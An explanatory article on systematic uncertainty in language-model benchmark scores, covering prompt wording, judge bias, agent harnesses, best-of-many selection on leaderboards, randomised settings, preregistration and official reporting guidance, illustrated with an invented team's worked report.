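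Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, define a model's true accuracy on a question as its average accuracy over all natural rewordings. They point out that a benchmark's author writes questions in a consistent style, so the effects of that style may not cancel out, no matter how many questions there are. They compared accuracy on the original wording with average accuracy over rewordings for seven small open models on eight tasks. They found a systematic difference in 38 of the 56 cases, and the largest differences were about 15 points. Some models did better on the original wording and others did worse, with no noticeable pattern.

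Their definition of true accuracy depends on which rewordings count as natural, which is a judgment call. A customer service benchmark might include misspelt questions, while one for exam preparation probably wouldn't. The same model could therefore have different true accuracies on the two benchmarks, and both could be correct.

### What cancels when two models are compared

Readers usually want to know which of two models is better, and for that purpose many systematic effects don't matter. Suppose the true accuracies of models A and B are θ_A and θ_B. A condition adds a common shift *c* to both scores and a further shift to each model, *d*_A and *d*_B. Leaving random noise aside, the scores are

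*x*_A = θ_A + *c* + *d*_A and *x*_B = θ_B + *c* + *d*_B,

and their difference is

*x*_A − *x*_B = (θ_A − θ_B) + (*d*_A − *d*_B).

The common shift *c* cancels in the difference, so a judge that adds 2 points to every model still gives the right difference, even though both scores are wrong. The model-specific shifts, which are the interaction between condition and model, remain. If they are independent with standard deviation σ_d, they contribute an error of √2 σ_d to the difference, compared with σ_d for a single score.

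For example, the team tests two more models on the same questions with the same wording, and all three judges grade the answers. Model A is the team's original model.

| Judge | A | B | C | A − B | A − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team's own | 72.0 | 69.0 | 70.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Most generous | 74.4 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Strictest | 70.5 | 67.0 | 71.9 | 3.5 | −1.4 |
| Standard deviation | 1.97 | 2.46 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 2.26 |

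The scores of A and B vary across judges, but A is about 3 points ahead of B under every judge. Between A and C, the leading model depends on the judge. The team couldn't have predicted this contrast from A's own uncertainty of 1.97 points. It has to calculate the difference between the two models under each judge and look at the spread of those differences.

The best design can therefore depend on the claim. Messing distinguishes a threshold decision, such as whether a model is at least 80% safe, from a ranking. The average effect of a prompt should be counted in the error for a threshold decision, but it cancels out in a ranking. If the team only wanted to compare A with B, it would gain little by paying for more judges and would do better to spend the money on more questions.

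This reduction in uncertainty does not apply to conditions that affect models in unrelated directions. The date in the system prompt is an example, since its effect had no common direction across the models in the study described earlier.

Random noise in the answers doesn't cancel either. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation*, ran four models of similar size 50 times with matched settings. A single run had up to a 42% chance of ranking two models in the opposite order from their long-run averages, depending on the pair and the benchmark. On GSM8K, two of the models averaged within 0.1 points of each other, and their order reversed 40% of the time. The order of those two hardly matters, but a reader with only one run wouldn't know how close they were.

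### Judges that grade some models more kindly

Strictness that a judge applies equally to all models cancels when the models are compared, so comparisons depend on whether judges treat models differently. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this directly, using 350,000 judgements from nine judges. The main design had 42 systems, made from 14 models with three prompts each, and every judge scored each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5.

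Anand asks how much of the variance in the systems' average scores reflects real differences between them. With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, that share is

σ_S² / (σ_S² + σ_SJ²),

where σ_S² is the variance between systems and σ_SJ² is the interaction between system and judge. More questions can't raise the share above this ceiling. On questions from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations, the ceiling was 0.60. Anand, following convention, wanted at least 0.80, which would have taken 25 judges with 30 questions.

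But the nine judges included an old model, a deliberately weak one, and a second copy of a judge already on the panel. With only the six current judges, the ceiling rose to 0.798 and the number of judges needed fell to five. On the other three question sets, a single current judge could reach 0.80. Whether the same data look alarming or comfortable depends on which population of judges Anand had in mind. Judges also disagreed 2.17 times as much across model families as within them, so a panel from one company would probably understate the uncertainty.

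The scoring method mattered more than the size of the panel. When Anand used MT-Bench's own instructions, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers, the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3 on matched material. When judges compared each system's answer with a fixed baseline and chose the better one, the ceiling rose to 0.986. This is plausibly because a judge who sees both answers together applies the same strictness to both, so much of its effect cancels out before there is a score.

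When a judge chooses between two answers, their order introduces a different systematic effect. On average, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. This would be harmless if the advantage were the same for all systems, but its standard deviation across systems was 7.3 points, and it reached 25 points for one of them. Judging every pair in both orders and averaging the results balances the advantage. Randomising the order is a weaker remedy. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026) shows that randomising and averaging gives the right ranking when items differ enough in quality, but can mislead about the difference between two groups, because a judge's scores don't rise in proportion to quality.

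Judges are also inconsistent with themselves. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models to choose between the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to match the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, so verdicts on ordinary pairs should be more consistent. The two judges' majority verdicts agreed on only 76% of questions, and repeating either judge can't reduce that disagreement.

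Anyone measuring this noise has to check that each repeated request produces a new reply. In Anand's study, 99.8% of repeated requests at first returned a stored copy of the earlier reply. A researcher who missed this would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

### When correcting the judge makes the comparison worse

In an earlier example, the team's judge accepted 6% of wrong answers and never rejected a right one, so the team could work backwards from its score of 72.0% to a corrected score of 70.2%. The team might be tempted to use the same 6% for every other model.

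Suppose the judge accepts 12% of model D's wrong answers, perhaps because D writes more persuasively. If D is actually correct 69.0% of the time, it will score 69.0 + 0.12 × 31.0 = 72.7%. Model A is 1.2 points better but appears 0.7 points worse. Applying A's correction to both models still leaves D ahead.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger reversal in real data. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The answer key showed that Gemma was ahead by 4.8 points. These are the estimates from two judges, with a minus sign where Gemma appeared to be behind:

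| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected grades | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Separate correction for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The 95% intervals excluded the true value for all the uncorrected estimates and all those with a shared correction. Both judges were poor at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones and considerably better with Qwen's. The shared correction divides by a measure of how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. When that number is small, the division magnifies any mismatch between the models.

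The separate correction in the table, PPI++, uses checked answers from each model to adjust that model's own score. It correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead. When judges are this bad, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for a better formula.

A panel of judges would not have given the team much warning here. The two judges' uncorrected estimates were only 1.2 points apart, but both were more than 16 points from the truth. Because the estimates were so close, the formula for combining variances would have given a small uncertainty. Only checked answers from both models would have revealed the problem.

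### Seventeen agents and six harnesses

For agents that run commands, the harness can favour some models over others, just as a judge can. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 17 models in six harnesses. The published leaderboard's intervals include only the variation between repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks, and they do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. Messing's intervals also include the variation from the choice of tasks and harness, and they overlap for all 16 pairs.

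He estimated the interaction between model and harness at 3.5 points, after matching the other settings. If each model's score under one harness typically differs by 3.5 points from what its overall ability and the harness's average effect would predict, the error on the difference between two models is

√(3.5² + 3.5²) = 4.9 points.

This source alone would make a 95% interval for the difference extend nearly 10 points either way, so Anthropic's advice to be sceptical of gaps under 3 points looks lenient. If the leaderboard averaged each model over all six harnesses, and those harnesses were a fair sample, the error from this source would fall to 4.9/√6 = 2.0 points.

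Whether the 4.9 belongs in the error bar depends on the claim. For someone who plans to use Terminus 2, the leaderboard's own harness, the interaction is part of how the models compare in that harness, so the 4.9 should be left out. It should be included in a claim about which model is better at command-line work in general, because the results come from only one harness. Leaderboard readers mostly seem to want the general comparison, though the ranking measures performance in Terminus 2.

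The reanalysis widens the intervals to account for both tasks and harnesses, so the loss of the four separations isn't evidence about harnesses alone. Overlapping intervals for two models don't prove that their difference is insignificant, although the interaction of 3.5 points makes small gaps doubtful by either method. Neighbours on a list of 17 are by construction the hardest pairs to separate. Models near opposite ends with a gap of 20 points would still be distinguishable despite an error of this size.

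Evaluators may be able to remove part of the interaction. Buchanan and colleagues found that the gap between two harnesses mostly disappeared when agents had more time. If a slow harness hurts slow models most, a longer time limit would reduce the interaction, and the remaining differences would better reflect how well each model works with each set of tools.

### Reporting the best of many set-ups

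An evaluator who can choose the set-up after seeing the results can use this variance to report a higher score. The invented team's best wording adds 1.1 points and its most generous judge adds 2.4. If these effects are independent, the team could report 75.5% instead of 72.0% without changing the model. Testing the chosen set-up on new questions removes the luck in picking a prompt, but it would not help much here because the judge would be just as generous with the new answers.

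If a developer tries *K* equally good candidates and the score of each has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the best of them exceeds the true value on average by

E[max(*Z*₁, …, *Z*_K)] × σ,

where the *Z*s are draws from a standard normal distribution. For the 27 private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, the first factor is about 2.0.

Voting noise falls as votes accumulate, but the effect of a particular judge and prompt doesn't. Messing calculated how many rating points a developer could gain by choosing the best of 27 if language models replaced the voters:

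| Who decides the matches | About 163 votes per model | 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
| One judge, one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Three judges, five prompts | 32 | 7 |

The larger vote count is the median for a model when it launches on the live leaderboard. A 41-point gain would give a model a 56% chance of beating an equally good rival, while a 10-point gain would give it a 51% chance.

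The figure of 41 is probably too high for a leaderboard that fixes its judge in advance. The same judge would then score all 27 versions, so its general strictness would cancel out when they are compared. The developer could still gain by finding the version whose style that particular judge scores highly. The calculation fits better when developers run a benchmark themselves and choose their own judge and prompt, since they can then also exploit the shift common to all versions.

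Trying many versions of a model and picking the highest scorer can be legitimate, because versions differ in quality and the choice partly selects for a better one. But a reader can't separate the improvement from the luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes this practice on Chatbot Arena. In its simulations, the highest rating a company found rose steadily as the number of private variants increased from 0 to 50.

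The top model on a benchmark tends to have an inflated score even when no results are hidden, because the model that ranks first is both good and lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimated this inflation for the top model on 14 benchmarks by repeatedly resampling the results. The estimate was positive on all 14, at every resample size tried. On six of them, the top ten models were within three standard errors of one another, so ranking first on those benchmarks is weak evidence that a model is the best.

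Selecting the best candidate is harder to correct for when some candidates are hidden, because the usual methods need every candidate's score. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) adjusts the published claim to account for hidden candidates. It presents this adjustment as an addition to Messing's wider intervals, since an interval that omits judge and prompt variation also makes the correction for hidden candidates too small. With noise of 5 rating points, the best of 27 candidates gains about 10 points on average, but if the true noise is 20 points, it gains about 40.

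## Designing the benchmark and reporting the result

A benchmark's designer can deal with many conditions once, for everyone who later uses it, instead of leaving each evaluator to work out afterwards how much they matter. When a condition turns out to affect the score, the designer can fix it at one setting, average over several settings, draw a random setting for each question, or adjust the condition until it no longer does.

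The invented team's prompt wording illustrates the downsides of the first three options. Scores under different wordings have a standard deviation of 0.89 points, and running the test once requires 500 answers.

| Choice | Answers needed | Uncertainty from wording (points) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix one wording | 500 | 0.89, or none if the claim names the wording | The result covers only that wording |
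| Average over five wordings | 2,500 | 0.40 | Five times the computing |
| Draw one of the five for each question | 500 | 0.40 | Little information about each wording |

If a wording shifts all questions about equally, using each of the five wordings on 100 questions produces the same average shift as using all five on every question. Either way, the uncertainty can't fall below 0.40, because the five wordings might all be a little better or worse than typical ones.

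Randomising makes it harder to see the effect of each wording. Each wording is used on a different set of 100 questions, so the error on the difference between two wordings' scores is more than 6 points, and the team could not reliably detect a gap of 2.2 points. It could recover the comparison by running five passes and rotating the wordings so that every question is asked in every wording. That takes 2,500 answers, the same as plain averaging.

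The remaining option is to adjust the condition until it stops affecting the score. This suits memory, time limits and answer length, which often stop having an effect above some value. It doesn't work for wording, because wording isn't a quantity that can be increased.

### Fixing the settings

Fixing a condition takes the least work, and it is the designer's version of Seryakov's advice to restrict the conclusion. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to fix conditions for many tests at once. It reports that published scores for Llama 2 13B on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, ranged from 48.8% to 67.6%. On one public leaderboard, Llama 2 13B was nearly level with Llama 3 8B (59.4% and 60.2%), but in Meta's document for the Llama 3 release it was 11 points behind (67.6% and 78.6%). The leaderboard compared the probabilities of the full answers, while Meta showed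 the model lettered options.

OLMES is a standard for running ten multiple-choice tests. It specifies the text around each question, five hand-picked worked examples per test, and how to turn a model's probabilities into an answer, with a written reason for each decision. For example, longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because they contain more words, and researchers had corrected for this in several ways. Gu and colleagues tried four methods on 15 models and chose one for each test.

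If a test has more than 1,500 questions, the standard uses a random 1,000 of them. Gu and colleagues argue that extra questions would add little, because other sources of variation, such as prompt formatting, generally matter more. For a model that scores 75% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, the standard error is 1.4 points with 1,000 questions and would be 0.4 with all 10,042. But the standard also fixes the prompt format, so people who follow it can't see how much the format affects their scores.

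Suppose a standard required the invented team's second wording, which scored 70.9%. Any laboratory that ran the same 500 questions four times would get a score within about a point of that, so the laboratories would agree with each other. But they would all be about 1.1 points below the average for the five wordings, just as a whole class measuring Seryakov's cube with the same faulty ruler would share the same error. The standard would make the scores reproducible without making them better estimates of how the model does when somebody else writes the instruction.

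Fixing the experimental conditions helps more with comparisons between models than with individual scores, because any shift common to all models cancels. It also prevents a developer from choosing a flattering set-up after seeing the scores.

Evaluators still ran tests in different ways after OLMES was published. Epoch AI later compared four libraries on GPQA-Diamond, which isn't one of the standard's ten tests, and found different instructions in each. The ten tests have also become dated. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes the methods of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, includes none of them in their original form in its contents. It lists two later versions of MMLU there, but one of these, MMLU-Pro, is already under "legacy", along with GPQA-Diamond. A standard that specifies each test by hand needs new work for every new test.

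### A different setting for each question

In *Instance-level Randomization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) proposed randomly drawing new worked examples, a task description, a prompt format and a set of option labels for each question. They run the whole test several times with fresh draws and report the average.

To see why this helps, consider how much the score of one run on *m* questions would vary if the evaluator kept drawing new settings:

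Var(score) = *v*/*m* + (1 − 1/*m*) *c*.

Here *v* is the average variance of the mark on one question, and *c* is the average covariance between the marks on two questions, or how far they rise and fall together. When all the questions share a setting, one that suits the model raises many marks at once, so *c* is positive. Adding questions shrinks the first term but not the second. When each question has its own setting, one that suits the model on one question doesn't affect the marks on the others, so *c* falls towards zero.

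With invented values of *v* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.001, a shared setting gives a standard deviation of 5.5 points on 100 questions and 3.5 on 1,000. Randomising reduces these to 4.5 and 1.4, so it helps much more on the longer test.

A similar formula applies to the average of *n* runs. If *V* is the variance of one run and *C* the covariance between two runs, then

Var(average) = (*V* − *C*)/*n* + *C*.

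If an evaluator changes the worked examples from run to run but always uses the same prompt format, every run contains the same format effect, and averaging over more runs will not remove it. Varying more conditions lowers *C*.

Li and colleagues tested the method on samples of 100 questions. As the theory predicts, the average correlation between questions fell, from 0.46 to 0.12 on HellaSwag and from 0.18 to 0.09 on Winogrande, a test of working out what a sentence refers to. The sizes are puzzling, because a correlation of 0.46 would make overall scores vary by about 30 points, and elsewhere in the paper they vary by only a few. These figures probably use a different definition of correlation.

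An evaluator who varied one condition between runs needed about 6.5 runs to bring the standard deviation of the average down to 2 points, while one who randomised every condition for each question needed about 3. The second evaluator both varied more conditions and changed them from question to question. Runs that varied several conditions but kept them the same for all questions fell in between, so randomising by question accounts for only part of the reduction in runs.

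The gain for rankings was smaller. Li and colleagues calculated the probability of ranking two models in the wrong order, averaged over a range of true differences between them. This average is proportional to the noise on the difference in scores. Randomising all four conditions reduced this average by 12% on MMLU-Pro, 24% on HellaSwag and BIG-Bench Hard, and 32% on Winogrande. An evaluator using fixed settings could get the same improvement by doing 1.3 to 2.1 times as many runs.

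Randomising also makes comparisons between models fairer. When Li and colleagues changed the worked examples, the scores of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 72B tended to move in opposite directions, so any fixed set of examples would favour one of them. They also report that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each scored significantly differently with their best and worst of eight sets of examples on all three tests. However, comparing the most extreme of 28 possible pairs exaggerates the significance, and only two of the six differences remain significant after correcting for this.

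Randomised scores can be reproduced if the designer publishes which setting each question received and uses the same assignment for every model. Sharing the assignment also keeps comparisons between models paired. Judges can be randomised too. If the invented team sent each answer to one of its three judges at random, the uncertainty from the choice of judge would fall from 1.97 to about 1.14 points without extra grading. Randomising the judges would not remove a fault that all three share.

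### Giving agents more than they need

Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, set its computing resource limits using the method from Anthropic's infrastructure experiment. Its maintainers ran the tasks with far more memory, processing power and time than the agents should need, and then chose limits that wouldn't affect the scores. Every task now has the same eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach.

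The limits work only for models like the ones in the calibration runs. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output limit. A later model that works even more slowly could make the time limit affect results again, so the maintainers will have to keep checking it.

Generous limits also change what the result means. An agent that takes seven hours over a task gets the same credit as one that finishes in ten minutes, so a buyer who cares about speed needs a second figure. Generous limits are still a good choice for somebody who wants to know whether an agent can do the work at all, and the benchmark's users don't each have to repeat the calibration.

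The maintainers also repaired 19 tasks and removed eight. Two of the removed tasks had become too easy, two had public solutions, models refused to do two, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. Removing tasks can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. On a 100-task benchmark, a model that solved 60 tasks would drop from 60% to 59.2% if the maintainers removed two that it had solved.

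Scores from different versions are therefore not always comparable, and the new version numbers tell users what to do with old results:

| Part of the version number that changes | Typical changes | Old results |
|---|---|---|
| First (4.0.0 to 5.0.0) | Tasks, prompts, tools, resources | Run the agents again |
| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | Grading code or judge | Grade the stored work again |
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Documentation, fixing the versions of outside software | Keep |

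In the invented example, a new wording would change the first number, because the model has to answer again. A new judge can grade the 2,000 saved answers, so it would change only the second number.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a similar scheme but puts bug fixes in the last part of the version number. This is less useful to leaderboard readers, since fixing a bug in the grading code can change every score. Terminal-Bench's rule also has a weakness, because pinning the version of an external package leaves old results valid only if the package hadn't already changed in a way that affected them.

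### Writing the plan before seeing the scores

The team found that its judge contributes 1.97 points of uncertainty, by far the largest systematic effect. It could now decide that the judge was part of the claim all along and report the score "as graded by" that model, which would reduce the systematic uncertainty from 2.3 points to 0.9. Readers couldn't distinguish this team from one that had chosen the narrow claim at the start, because both would report the same numbers.

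A dated plan solves this problem. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues set out a six-phase protocol: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. At the end of the third phase, before collecting data, the evaluator files the plan in a repository that records the date. This is *preregistration*, which medicine and psychology adopted because researchers were reporting only the analyses that came out well. Carro and colleagues see the same incentive among AI developers, who can choose the benchmarks, metrics and comparisons that make their models look good.

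The protocol lets an evaluator change a preregistered plan, for instance if pilot runs reveal a fault, as long as the final report explains the changes. The plan can also stay private at first or go only to a trusted reviewer, which matters for tests of dangerous abilities. A private plan gives weaker protection, because an evaluator could write it after running the test. Carro and colleagues argue that public registration with outside feedback discourages this, since a reviewer may ask for changes that can't be made once the data exist.

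For systematic uncertainties, the plan should specify the conditions, the class of each, the settings to try, the number of passes and the rule for turning scores into an uncertainty. It should also state what result would count as a failed check. Otherwise a team can keep testing new wordings until the spread looks small, or stop looking for faults once the score looks right.

It isn't yet clear how much PREP-Eval would improve AI evaluations in practice. Carro and colleagues demonstrate it on five existing studies and one hypothetical one, so none of their examples is a real study that followed it from the start. The main evidence for preregistration comes from other sciences, where it tends to reduce false positives, according to Carro and colleagues.

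### The team's report

Before writing up its result, the invented team reads 100 of its reference answers and finds no errors. The error rate across all the reference answers could still be up to about 3%.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model correctly answers about 72% of short questions of this kind when asked plainly for a one-sentence answer, with a few worked examples and no tools. Language models graded the answers. |
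| Result | 72.0 ± 1.9 (statistical) ± 2.3 (systematic), each one standard deviation |
| Baseline | 500 questions, four passes, temperature 1.0, at most 1,000 tokens per answer, uncompressed weights, blanks count as wrong; exact wording and examples; versions of the model, engine, judge and test code |
| Conditions varied | Wording and judge (details below) |
| Checks passed | Five orders of the examples: range 0.7 points, no more than noise. Cut-off answers: under 1% with every wording used. Reference answers: no errors in 100. |
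| Mistakes repaired | A sixth wording lacked the request for one sentence and scored 51.0. With the request restored, it scored 72.4. |
| Not tested | Other inference engines; dates other than the days of the test; agreement between the judges and human graders |
| Changes to the plan | Added the order of the examples before the first run. Added the sixth wording after seeing the scores for the other five. |

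The systematic uncertainty has three components:

| Source | Settings | Shift from the baseline (points) | Uncertainty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 5 | −1.1, +0.6, −0.6, +1.1 | 0.89 |
| Judge | 3 | +2.4, −1.5 | 1.97 |
| Interaction of wording and judge | 15 combinations | −1.6 beyond the sum of the separate shifts, for the second wording and strictest judge | 0.8 |

Added in quadrature, these come to 2.3 points. Combined with the statistical uncertainty, the total is about 3.0.

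Listing the components, and not just the total of 3.0 points, lets readers adapt the result to their own question. Someone who will always use the team's judge can drop the judge and interaction components, which leaves a total of 2.1 points. Someone planning a test with 2,000 questions knows that only the 1.9 points will shrink, not the 2.3.

The claim is also more precise than the team's original one. The failed sixth wording showed that asking for one sentence matters, at least with a limit of 1,000 tokens, so the claim now includes that request. It also specifies that the graders are language models, because the team has no human grades.

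If another laboratory runs the model on a different engine and gets 66%, the "not tested" entry is the first place to look for an explanation. It is also the easiest entry to leave out, because it makes the work look unfinished.

### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, which covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Comments closed on March 31. No final version appears among NIST's announcements up to early December 2026, and the International Network's guidance from July still links to the draft. NIST has also published a draft on another subject, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). SI stands for superintelligence, and uplift is how much it helps people carry out a task.

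NIST's draft on benchmarks acknowledges that a statistical analysis may not account for prompt format or the task's environment, which "may introduce random or systematic variations", according to a passage quoted by Princeton researchers in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The draft also discusses sensitivity analyses and advises evaluators to qualify their claims. The researchers want it to go further, and suggest running every task several times while varying the phrasing, the data formats and the faults in the surrounding software, then reporting how much performance changes.

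They would publish that change as a score for robustness, a property of the model, rather than as an uncertainty on its accuracy. The same runs can serve both purposes. A company about to deploy an agent needs the robustness score to judge whether rephrasing a request will make the agent fail, while someone reading a leaderboard needs the uncertainty to judge how far to trust the 72%.

The International Network's guidance, which the UK's AI Security Institute announced in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), covers most of the template's baseline entry. The Network asks evaluators to record the model and code versions, the company serving the model, and all prompts and settings. It also asks them to keep the full logs of the model and the judge, and to compare a sample of the judge's decisions with human decisions, which the invented team hasn't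 done.

The Network's guidance is to report uncertainty with standard errors, confidence intervals or something similar. The team could satisfy this by reporting 72.0 ± 1.9 without mentioning that another judge would have given 74.4. The Network doesn't ask for a separate systematic uncertainty or a list of untested conditions.

The Network defines preregistration more strictly than many researchers would. Its definition includes drafting and approving the report of the results before the evaluator sets up the model for testing. The template above could serve as that draft, with the numbers left blank.

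To detect when a hosting company is running a model badly, the Network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large discrepancies. This will catch some real faults, but it risks introducing the bias that Barlow described, so an evaluator should check the logs just as carefully when the scores match.

### Does it take ten times as long?

Seryakov estimates that studying systematic effects multiplies the running time by ten. The invented team saw a similar increase. Its main result took 2,000 answers, and the five wordings and five orders together took 18,000. The faulty sixth wording and its repaired version brought the total to 22,000, or 11 times the original.

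The team chose an expensive design, however. It measured every setting with four full passes and changed one condition at a time. These are some alternatives:

| Design | Answers | Multiple of the main result | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result only | 2,000 | 1 | Nothing about systematic effects |
| Two more judges grade the stored answers | 2,000 | 1 | Effect of the judge |
| Five wordings in rotation, one pass each | 2,500 | 1.25 | Average over wordings; a rough idea of each one's effect |
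| Eight-run screening, one pass each | 4,000 | 2 | Effects of up to seven conditions, each to within 0.57 points |
| Five wordings and five orders, one at a time | 18,000 | 9 | Effect of each setting, to within 0.57 points |

The screening design estimates each effect with the same error as the team's own design, costs less than a quarter as much, and covers more conditions. But it tests only two settings per condition, and an interaction between conditions can look like the effect of a single one. It would be sensible to regrade the stored answers first, then screen the remaining conditions, and run the extra passes only on those that turn out to matter. A small pilot can show whether even these steps are necessary.

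Savings like these matter more for agents, whose runs are expensive. Running SWE-bench Verified ten times would take 5,000 attempts. Eight screening runs would take 4,000 and, with the median noise that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, would estimate seven effects to within about 1.1 points each. Even 4,000 attempts is a lot for a small laboratory. The Network leaves open which of its recommendations an evaluator with little money should put first.

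Testing these conditions also takes people's time, not just computing time. The team found its faulty wording by reading replies, and a design that used less computing time would have left just as much to read for each suspicious score. Benchmark maintainers are better placed to do this work than users, because they can repair a task or set a time limit once for everybody. Users would then need to vary only the conditions they choose themselves, such as the judge or the inference engine, and check that the maintainers' settings still suit the model they are testing.
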